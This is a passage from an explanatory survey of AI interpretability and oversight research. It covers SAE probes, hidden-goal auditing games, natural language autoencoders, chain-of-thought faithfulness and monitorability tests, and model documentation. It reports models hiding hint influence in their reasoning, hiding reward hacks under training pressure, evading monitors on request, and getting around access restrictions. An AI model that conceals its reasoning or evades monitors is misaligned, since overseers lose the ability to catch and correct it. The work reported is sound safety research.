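Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to improve probes. With only ten labeled letters, picking out one feature that means "young applicant" should be easier than fitting thousands of separate weights. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

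Their SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The researchers compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the raw activations. In most of the tests, they chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and then compared the two choices on separate test data. This imitates how someone would choose a method in practice, and it prevents a lucky result on the test data from making SAEs look better than they are.

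| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing | Slightly worse on average; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
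| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with changes such as a new language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in the label noise and distribution shift settings, because validation data would have been misleading there.

They also investigated why SAE probes did poorly on shifted data. For three tasks, they took the eight most important features and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms, but another of the eight responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. Irrelevant features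 therefore explain part of the weakness. Another likely cause is that an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so its features leave out information that a probe on the raw activations can still use.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They had predicted that a probe with a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but report that this was mostly wrong. They also got poor results on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model).

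AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues released the same year, compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering models. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models best, and fine-tuning came second. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task. They also did no better than the single pair of prompts in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Shone and Dunlap found that even ordinary neurons, selected without any extra training, steered models about as well as trained methods did.

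### Random features can score almost as well

SAEs might still describe what a network represents even if simpler methods outperform them in these comparisons. Researchers usually cite low reconstruction error and convincing feature labels as evidence that SAEs do this. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those measures are good evidence.

The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features compressed into 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation. But TopK found only 43% of the true features, and the other three types found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the rare concepts, which an auditor may care about most.

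Next they trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but restricted what some of them could learn. One version had random feature directions that never changed. Another had a random encoder, so chance determined which texts would activate each feature. A third could adjust its directions but had to keep each one close to its random starting point. If the usual measures detect real learning, these versions should do much worse than a normal SAE:

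| Measure | Restricted SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A description score of 0.90 is much less impressive when a partly random network scores 0.87. But "close to random" overstates how random the third version was, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a turn of 37 degrees is enough to give a direction a similarity of 0.6 to nearly any concept. That version could therefore learn quite a lot. The experiment shows that the measures are poor at telling good SAEs from bad ones, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

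### New combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that probes have a related weakness. If a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, it can be impossible for a linear probe to read a concept, even one stored as a straight direction in the activations. With a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, their formulas imply that a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a nonlinear one needs about 920. A typical model has around 4,096. The formulas ignore constant factors, so these figures are rough, but the gap is large.

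Probes and SAEs can both fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination. Suppose some training letters combine missed payments with short contracts, and others combine short contracts with self-employment, but none combine missed payments with self-employment. A probe can be perfect on the training combinations and still fail on letters with missed payments and self-employment. SAEs have trouble too, partly because the encoder applies one fixed calculation to every text. In the two-neuron example, an encoder that only multiplies the activations by each feature's direction gives missed payments and football a strength of 0.5 each when both are present. The correct strengths are both 1, and a method that searches for the best strengths separately for each text would find them.

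FISTA, one such search method, handled new combinations almost perfectly when given the true feature directions, but it did not close the gap when given the directions an SAE had learned. The larger problem is therefore that SAEs learn the wrong directions. An older method of learning directions worked better on small problems but also failed when there were many concepts.

On real activations from Pythia-70M, a tiny language model, a search method with learned directions was the only label-free method to beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, though SAEs are easier to beat than probes. These results suggest that the idea behind SAEs may be sounder than its current implementations. Nobody has yet shown how to learn good directions for a large model.

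### Finding what nobody was looking for

In every test so far, researchers start with a known concept and measure how well a method detects or changes it. SAEs have a better record when the concept is unknown. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes them as "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, even though they do worse than probes and steering vectors on known concepts. For example, researchers used SAEs to discover that language models have internal features for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

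The clearest test is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, with methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behavior. A probe would have been little use at the start because the teams didn't know what to label. But Anthropic later noted that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace odd behavior back to the training data, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

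SAEs also produce far too much output to read through. If 50 features are active for each token, an answer of 500 tokens has 25,000 feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE, so the same answer would have 50 feature activations.

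In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic. The strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know.

Der and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the features. It identified the right turn among ten 74% of the time from the turn-averaged features and 95% of the time from ordinary features, which often point to specific words. But it chose the turn-averaged features as the better complete description 77% of the time. These results are preliminary, and a language model's preference for a description isn't evidence that the description is faithful.

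Simpler tools for exploration are also improving. The Jacobian lens estimates how changing one layer's activations would affect the model's later output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made the lens more accurate by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The resulting lens is a single table of numbers for each layer, yet it can reveal intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

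### Asking a model to describe activations in words

A newer approach trains a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about activations without using features. The oracle takes the activations as part of its input, along with a question such as "Does this applicant seem young?" Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know and hope that it will also be right about ones they don't.

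Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It starts with three copies of the same model. The first is the model under study. The second takes an activation from the first and describes it in text. The third tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The second and third copies train together, and their reward is higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The method works like an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

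Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of its auditing game in which the auditor couldn't see the training data behind the hidden goal. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoders' descriptions also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. These results are useful, but the auditor's success rate is too low to certify that a model is safe.

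The new risk is that the descriptions can be convincing but wrong. One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful. It rewards them for helping the third copy rebuild the activation, and a false detail could do that if the copy that writes the description and the third copy have both come to use it as a code. An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text.

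In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs that Claude recognized the test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this in its reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, the figure was 26%. In real conversations it was under 1%, so the method doesn't find these signs in every kind of transcript.

But the copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model. If an activation contains enough detail about an artificial-looking scenario, the copy could infer that the scenario is a test. A description such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" would then reflect the copy's own inference. As with a probe, the information in the activations may also play no part in the model's behavior. An intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence. Anthropic advises reading the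 descriptions for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each activation requires hundreds of tokens of description.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced introspection adapters on its *Alignment Science Blog*. This related technique trains a model to report behaviors that it learned in fine-tuning. These reports need the same kind of checking.

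### Full reverse engineering or practical results?

The disappointing results for SAEs helped change what leading research teams work on. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured its progress mainly by reconstruction error. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year because nobody knew how useful a lower error was. The team now advocates "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a task, such as finding a hidden goal in a model, that has a checkable result and stands in for a real safety goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and build something more complicated only when those fail.

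Nanda, Engels and colleagues give several reasons. SAEs still have large errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models increasingly act over many steps and use tools, which makes a complete account of their behavior much more complicated. Partial understanding has already been useful, since researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 while knowing very little about how it recognized tests. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities in two to five years.

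Anthropic, long the best-known group pursuing the more ambitious program, has made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

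One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have caused incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to establish why. Basic science remains part of the team's plan.

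Supporters of full reverse engineering argue that practical methods mostly find what someone thought to test for. A company that wants to rule out deception, and not merely fail to find it, needs something closer to a complete account of the model. In the pragmatists' own example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie that lacks one. Cammarata adds that pessimism about reverse engineering rests on the wrong evidence, because an SAE only approximates the network, and its failures may reveal little about whether people can understand the network itself.

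Cammarata has a point about SAEs, but the pragmatists don't need to refute him. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and ask only that researchers judge it by its results on real tasks. Researchers can test neurons on the same tasks as SAEs, and so far neurons have worked better for steering than for detection. Cammarata's side would have stronger evidence if, in an auditing game, people who read neurons and circuits found a hidden goal that probes, prompting and natural language autoencoders all missed.

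## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be trusted?

Anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer, whereas reading its activations requires its weights. The reply is easy to read but may have little to do with the real cause. The chain of thought that a model writes before answering is better evidence because it can affect the answer, and monitors that read it catch misbehavior that the answer alone doesn't reveal. But the chain of thought often leaves out things that influenced the model, and it is becoming less informative in some of the newest models.

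### Three kinds of account

Suppose the bank's tool recommends declining an applicant, and the loan officer asks why. The model then writes an explanation that fits the conversation so far. This explanation can't have caused the recommendation, which came first. It is accurate only if the model can report on its own computation, an ability called introspection. Otherwise, the explanation may only be plausible. The same doubt arose when researchers compared credit models' stated views with their Shapley values.

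A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and reads it back as it writes each later token, so the reasoning can change the answer. But the prompt may already have largely determined the answer. For example, it may have made the model nearly certain to decline, in which case the reasoning has little effect on the decision.

The officer could also ask the model for a prediction: "Would you still decline if the job contract ended in December?" Running the edited prompt would show whether the prediction is right, but a success rate is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. If the recommendation stays the same after 90 of 100 edits, a model that always predicts "no change" will be right 90% of the time.

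Ordinary explanations can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. In 2026, Harry Mayne and colleagues evaluated 18 leading models and concluded that the models' explanations do help. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites that study as a possible way to compare models from different developers. An explanation can pass such a test and still be incomplete, since it only has to improve on predictions made without it.

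### The hint test

Much of the evidence on chains of thought comes from the hint test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." They keep the cases where the answer changes to C. The cue caused the change in those cases, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions and the cue changes 200 answers. If the reasoning mentions the professor in 50 of those 200 cases, the score is 25%. In the other 150, the model argued for C without mentioning the cue that had changed its answer.

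The score is only approximate. Sampling would have changed some answers even without the cue. If a second run of the original questions moves 30 answers to the hinted option, the cue probably caused only about 170 of the 200 changes, and the real score could be as high as 50/170, or 29%. The test also leaves out the 800 answers that didn't change, although the cue may have made the model more confident in some of them. Finally, the score counts mentions of the cue that don't admit its influence, such as "The professor says C, but I'll work it out myself", even if the model then follows the professor.

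The biggest gap in these tests is that researchers can test only the cues they thought to plant. A model that always mentions a cue about professors might never mention one about postcodes. A low score is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful, but a high score is only weak evidence that it is faithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. In one experiment, every solved example in the prompt had (A) as its correct answer. The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to, but models trained to reason at length also left out what influenced them. In 2025, Anthropic tested several, including its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and found that they mentioned such influences as little as 25% of the time.

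### The reasoning reveals more than the answer

Many people see only a model's final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much they miss, using 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from two standard tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. The prompts contained one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases the model gave the hinted answer instead of the correct one. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint:

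| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with keywords in the reasoning but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained the keywords 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. Models usually acknowledged the hint openly when it was a professor's opinion, but when it was improper, such as stolen information, 62.7% of cases had the keywords only in the reasoning.

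The contrast between reasoning and answers is probably real, but the 88% of cases with keywords in the reasoning overstates faithfulness. The keywords include "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Reasoning is also much longer than an answer, so it has more chances to contain them. For hints from a professor, keywords appeared in the reasoning in about 97% of cases. But in an earlier study of the same data, Young had a language model judge the full reasoning, and the faithfulness score for these hints was only 53.9%. Young also selected cases because the answer matched the hint, without checking that the hint had changed the answer. A model that would have answered wrongly anyway would sometimes pick the hinted option by chance.

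These models show their full reasoning. A company may instead show users, such as loan officers, a summary of a model's reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that summarizing can remove doubts and self-corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Cues in emails and documents

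In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message. The bank's tool also reads credit reports, policies and emails that other software retrieves, and any of these could influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cue's location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They wrote 5,000 prompts with cues about what the user prefers and 100 without, and ran them three times on 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion weights.

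In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, that the model has to infer them from. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model follows the cue silently:

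silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those state the decision, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misreading the cues doesn't seem to explain these differences. When the researchers asked 11 of the models which side a cue pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time.

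Instructions helped only a little. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap between user and tool by at most 7 points. Asking it to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the model silently adopted cues in the user's message more often.

The exact rates are uncertain. With a second judge model, the rates of stated decisions were higher for every model, but the gaps were the same. Each question also has two sides, so some answers will match the cue by chance, and in those cases the reasoning has no decision to state. Chance matches can't easily explain the gap between user and tool, because the text of the cue was identical and answers followed it at broadly similar rates (43% to 58%) in all four conditions.

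This is more worrying for the bank than the older hint tests. If the applicant's file contains an email in which a manager complains about self-employed borrowers, the email could affect the recommendation without ever being mentioned in the reasoning. The software's retrieval log would at least show that the model had read the email.

### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests look for rationalization, where the model writes a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Davies and Bearman describe two other ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The text may work as scaffolding, where writing more tokens gives the model more computation but the words don't describe that computation. Or the text may be a code, where the choice or order of words carries information an ordinary reader can't see.

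Researchers test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning and letting the model continue. If they cut it short or insert errors and the answer stays the same, the answer didn't depend on that text. If they paraphrase it and the model gets worse at the task, its performance probably depended partly on the exact wording.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that models can still reach correct answers after such damage. Two 2026 studies that Young cites suggest that the end of a chain is especially unreliable, so a reader who skips to the last paragraph may be reading the part that affected the answer least. One study found that the text has less and less effect on the answer after the first 70% to 85% of the chain. The other used probes on the activations and found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing.

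### Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful

Suppose the bank's agent mistakes a monthly salary for a yearly one, as in the earlier example, and its reasoning includes the line "annual income: £3,000". A reader can spot the mistake from that line, even if the reasoning gives a false account of why the model recommended a refusal.

There is also reason to expect a model's chain of thought to contain some of its actual reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that difficult reasoning needs working memory to store intermediate results. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it writes the next token. Longer sequences of steps therefore have to pass through the text, which the model writes and then reads back.

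A hint test doesn't involve this constraint, since a model can copy a professor's answer without writing any steps. A model that scores poorly on hint tests may therefore still write informative reasoning on harder tasks. However, while the argument shows that a long computation must use the text, it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand how the computation uses it.

Researchers call this second property monitorability, meaning how well someone who reads a model's reasoning or actions can tell what it is doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed a set of tests for it at OpenAI. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint affected its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is:

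monitorability = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. Guan and colleagues found that most leading models at the time were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence, because either can be present without the other. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two case studies. In one, DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in code. The researchers found a direction in its activations linked to identifying a flaw, and neutralizing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning corresponds to something that affects the answer. But when three OpenAI models judged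 whether each of DeepSeek's analyses was correct, partly correct or incorrect, they were right 42% of the time, even though they could see the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. That is lower than the 53% they would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

The other case study had the opposite result. A monitor reliably identified the answers that a hint from an authority had changed, but seven kinds of analysis of the model's internals couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified. A simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor at all.

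These studies are too small to show how often a model's account has one property without the other. The first study's evidence for faithfulness is also modest, since one of the random directions changed 11 verdicts. But the studies do show why a developer can't report one property and claim the other. The bank needs monitorability to catch a misread payslip, but it also needs faithfulness, which is harder to establish, to give an applicant the true reason for a refusal.

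### GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with OpenAI's leading model on September 3, 2026, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." OpenAI used the tests from Guan and colleagues to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

When nobody encouraged the models to hide anything, a monitor that read only a model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol. Most of the difference came from length. Astra's chains of thought were shorter and often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and Astra was more likely than Sol to write almost nothing. When the researchers compared chains of the same length, the gap mostly closed among the longer ones.

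However, Astra's reasoning remained less revealing, even at longer lengths, on health questions designed to test the influence of a patient's opinion and in a test of destructive actions. The researchers' change to the prompt shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The hint test measures the same failure. In coding tasks that were impossible without cheating, the difference was partly in wording. Astra tended to describe its workaround as an ordinary way of organizing code, while Sol more openly described its own as getting around the rule.

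A monitor that saw only actions and final answers scored higher with Astra than with Sol. In the health questions, Astra's answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, even though its reasoning was less informative. Some of the other gains came from flaws in the tests. But a monitor that could see everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse with Astra.

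OpenAI also reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that it may be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could this way. That weakens the working-memory argument, because a model that can do more between tokens depends less on writing things down. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

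OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because Astra obeyed restrictions more often than Sol in other tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the chain of thought, which has become less informative, so part of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. Tests of the model's actions are more convincing. When a warning or an access restriction stood between the model and its task, Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

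### Why reasoning is becoming less informative

In September, OpenAI was unsure of the cause, but it was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it in training. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the system card, objects that OpenAI didn't consider the pre-training data, which may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

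OpenAI published a broader study on November 10. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined two stand-ins for monitorability. One is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, which is how well it can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out. They report which stages of development affect each one:

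| Factor | What it can increase |
|---|---|
| Better text prediction by the base model | Ability without written reasoning |
| Some changes to the architecture | Ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on text written by models | Controllability |

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a base model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, so the first row of the table implies that ordinary progress makes models harder to monitor. Pachocki and colleagues expect this to happen as models become more intelligent, though they call both measures imperfect proxies.

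draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. A correlation across models isn't proof of a cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. But the mechanism is plausible, because a network that predicts text better probably gets more done in each run.

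The November finding on architecture and the Astra system card, where OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes weren't to blame, can both be true, because the finding is about ability without written reasoning and the system card's statement was about controllability. News reports described Astra as a "looped transformer", a design that allows more reasoning between tokens, but according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

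Training doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that monitorability can rise early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It didn't rise in every case, and whether it did depended strongly on how diverse the training data was.

Developers might also train for monitorability directly, but the obvious method, rewarding reasoning that looks good to a monitor, is risky. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an experiment from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text, the share of reward hacks (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions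 of hacking stayed roughly constant. Under pressure, the model seems to have kept hacking but mentioned it less often.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a monitor and instead adds a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, so that a reader can better predict that output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and it had some benefits for models whose reasoning they hadn't altered. But reasoning can predict an output without revealing its cause. For example, "I will recommend declining" predicts the recommendation but doesn't give an applicant the reason for it.

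Other developers report mixed results. Google DeepMind's October report described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models but found its reasoning readable and informative, Davies and Bearman write. The report assessed controllability as no higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same length of reasoning. This offers limited reassurance, because Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Anthropic's late-September system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by AISI on December 2, reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of models.

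### What developers disclose

These reports are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose that every leading developer disclose the same five things. They start from five conditions that have to hold for monitoring to work, and choose one disclosure for each from a list of 21 candidates. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three companies got the same marks:

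| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Result for all three |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to | Access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with relevant details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | An average readability score from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| It reflects the real computation | Scores on tests for rationalization, scaffolding and hidden codes, before and after post-training | Partial |
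| A monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that the monitoring system misses | Partial |
| The reasoning adds to what actions reveal | Results for monitors that see actions only, reasoning only, and both | Full |

A mark of "full" means the company reports the results, whether or not they are good. OpenAI gets a "full" on the last line partly because it published the figures on Astra.

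Davies and Bearman argue that reporting all five items is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. The audit supports a weaker claim, since no company has yet provided everything they ask for on four of the five. On faithfulness, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish some results but measure it differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. Architectural details may be the hardest to obtain, because companies worry about leaks to competitors.

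They don't tell developers which tests to use, partly to make the scores harder to game and partly to let companies adopt better tests as they appear. As a result, two companies could both comply but publish numbers that nobody can compare. Most of the figures also come from the developers' own private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators inside the companies, or an independent organization, to repeat the audit with access that the public doesn't have.

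## What can documentation and test scores say about a general-purpose model?

Most people who choose, use or regulate a language model never see its activations or its full chain of thought, so they depend on the developer's documentation and published test scores. Documentation works well for basic facts, such as a model's developer and license. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use to describe and no single accuracy to report, and most developers reveal little about their training data. Test scores are also hard to interpret because they can change with the instructions, the grading method and whether the model recognizes the test.

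### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. At the time, developers had no standard way to report how well a model worked and for whom, and people often found a model's errors only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found as a graduate student at MIT that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

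One of the paper's two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to pictures, but not judging emotions. The results by age and sex show that the program's "smiling" labels are wrong more often for older men than for other groups.

The card has nine sections. Here is how one might fill them in for the bank's old classifier and for a language model:

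| Section | The bank's classifier | A general-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details (developer, date, version, type, license, contact) | Easy | Mostly easy, though the architecture may be secret |
| Intended use, and uses to avoid | Scoring personal loans, not mortgages | Almost any task involving text, apart from a list of banned uses |
| Factors that may affect performance | Age, sex, region | Also the task, language, prompt and tools |
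| Metrics | Share of correct predictions at the 0.8 threshold | A different measure for each task |
| Evaluation data | Old loans with known outcomes | Many separate tests, some of them private |
| Training data | One table of past loans | Web pages, books, code, conversations and text written by other models |
| Results for each group and combination of groups | One table | One table per task |
| Ethical considerations | Unfair refusals | Risks from every possible use |
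| Caveats and recommendations | Few self-employed applicants in the test | Too many gaps to list |

The first section still works, and the version it records has become more important because providers keep updating their models. The paper's other sample card covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The earlier version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, so anyone who relied on the old card would misjudge the later version.

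Intended use is much harder to fill in. Liao and Wortman Vaughan observe that even the inputs and outputs of a language model are difficult to specify, so providers tend to list uses such as "summarization" or show sample prompts and answers. The samples can mislead readers, since a company will naturally choose ones that worked.

A developer can in principle report performance by group, but the number of results quickly becomes unmanageable. Separate figures for 20 tasks, 10 languages and six age groups would cover 1,200 combinations. Measuring each to within about five percentage points takes around 400 test cases, or 480,000 in total. The bank, which has one task and one language, would need only 2,400 for the same six age groups. The bank could often fill in the fields that the developer can't, so it makes sense to write a second card for the finished lending tool.

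### Datasheets and training data

A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a description of its properties and recommended uses. Their questions fall into seven groups:

| Group | Typical question | Answer for text collected from the web |
|---|---|---|
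| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and who paid for it? | Easy |
| Composition | How many items are there, and do any contain sensitive information? | Software can count the items, but nobody can list all the personal details |
| Collection | Did the people concerned know and agree? | Mostly not |
| Preprocessing | What did the creators remove, change or label? | The developer knows |
| Uses | Are there tasks it should not be used for? | Hard to foresee |
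| Distribution | Who else will get the data, and under what license? | Different texts have different owners |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors and announces updates? | The developer can answer, but each new collection changes the data |

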